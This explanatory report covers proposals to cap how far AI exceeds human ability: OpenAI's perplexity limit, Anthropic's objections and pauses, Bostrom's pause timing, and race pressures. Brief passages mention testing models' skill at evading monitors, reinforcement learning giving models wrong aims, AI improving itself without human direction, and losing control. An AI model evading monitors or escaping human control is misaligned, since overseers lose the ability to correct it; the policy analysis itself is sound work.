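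Pachocki published values for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The third column below shows each value as a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | reason usefully step by step |
| An internal model | 0.76 | 47% | solve open problems in mathematics |
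| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

On this scale, everything from fluent conversation to research mathematics falls within ten percentage points. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted where on the chart each ability would appear.

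This is a serious problem for a limit on how far AI may exceed people, because the measure doesn't show where human ability falls on it. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. Measured by perplexity, AI was therefore already superhuman when it could not reliably do school arithmetic. Developers could agree to stop at 0.70, but they could not tell from that number how far above human ability it would be.

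Pachocki nevertheless wants some limit soon. When OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to open mathematical problems began arriving one after another. He thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone, such as developing a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

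### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most basic is that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, with Anthropic's index of overall ability in the last column:

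| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In that time models went from below gold-medal level to winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed much of AI's passage through the human range.

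Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A developer could change the training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report. A cap on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

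Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that laboratories with different data cannot easily compare their figures. OpenAI also proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give it. Kaplan would add tests of a finished model's overall ability and of its skill at evading monitors, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors inside the companies. This mixture is harder to game than one number, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a company has exceeded the limit.

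### Pauses, and who would enforce them

On the day OpenAI made its proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If AI did all the work of building its successor and took six months each time, such a wait would slow development without stopping it, stretching each generation to eight or nine months.

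The plans differ most over who decides. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI relies on an agreement among companies and has not said where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify even Anthropic's six-week delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts.

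Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called the same day for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Requiring human control would not hold AI at human level, though, because an AI far smarter than any human could satisfy the rule as long as people were able to oversee it. Altman and Brockman doubt that people could.

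In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Long delays do harm because people keep dying of causes that a superintelligence might cure. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

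A simplified version of the reasoning shows why the pause would be brief. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if people launch it now, q the chance if they wait a year, and m the chance that a person dies of something else during that year. Waiting is better for that person when

(1 − m) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

About 0.75% of people die each year. Suppose safety research lowers the risk that AI causes extinction from 20% to 15% in the first year, to 14% in the second and to 13.6% in the third. A person's chance of surviving is 80% if AI is launched immediately, 84.4% after a one-year pause, 84.7% after two years and 84.5% after three. The best pause is two years, because in the third year research removes less risk than ordinary deaths add. Anyone who also counts future generations will want a longer pause, because extinction, unlike a delay, would prevent all of them from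 living.

Pausing just before superintelligence also requires people to recognize when they are about to reach it. If they stop too early, the system they study may differ from the one that turns out to be dangerous, but waiting too long risks losing control. Bostrom's plan therefore depends on reliable signs, which evaluators are finding harder to obtain.

### Pressure to keep going

A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers while its rivals carry on. OpenAI reports that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to similar standards. Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Both companies might prefer that everyone stop rather than race, but each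 does better by continuing unless it can check that the others have stopped.

Amodei hopes that by staying at the front, Anthropic can show that responsible practices are possible and lead others to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to superintelligence for this reason makes its competitors race too, and that it could set the same example from second place.

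The usual argument against a national slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They save effort by training on American models' outputs and adopting methods that American companies have already proved, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

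The relationship between computing power and ability supports the same conclusion. At Ryan Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose less than 0.4 standard deviations. If effective compute grows about eighteenfold a year, the company would make up that loss in three months. The actual loss would be larger, because the company would also have less computing power for experiments, but still much smaller than halving its computing power suggests.

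ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let companies keep building but make them hold each new model longer for testing. This would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for something to copy. But it would not slow the growth of AI's abilities, and the public would also wait longer for new models. Unless companies had to disclose what their unreleased models could do, the rule would make it more likely that a laboratory's AI could pass through the human range without anyone outside noticing.
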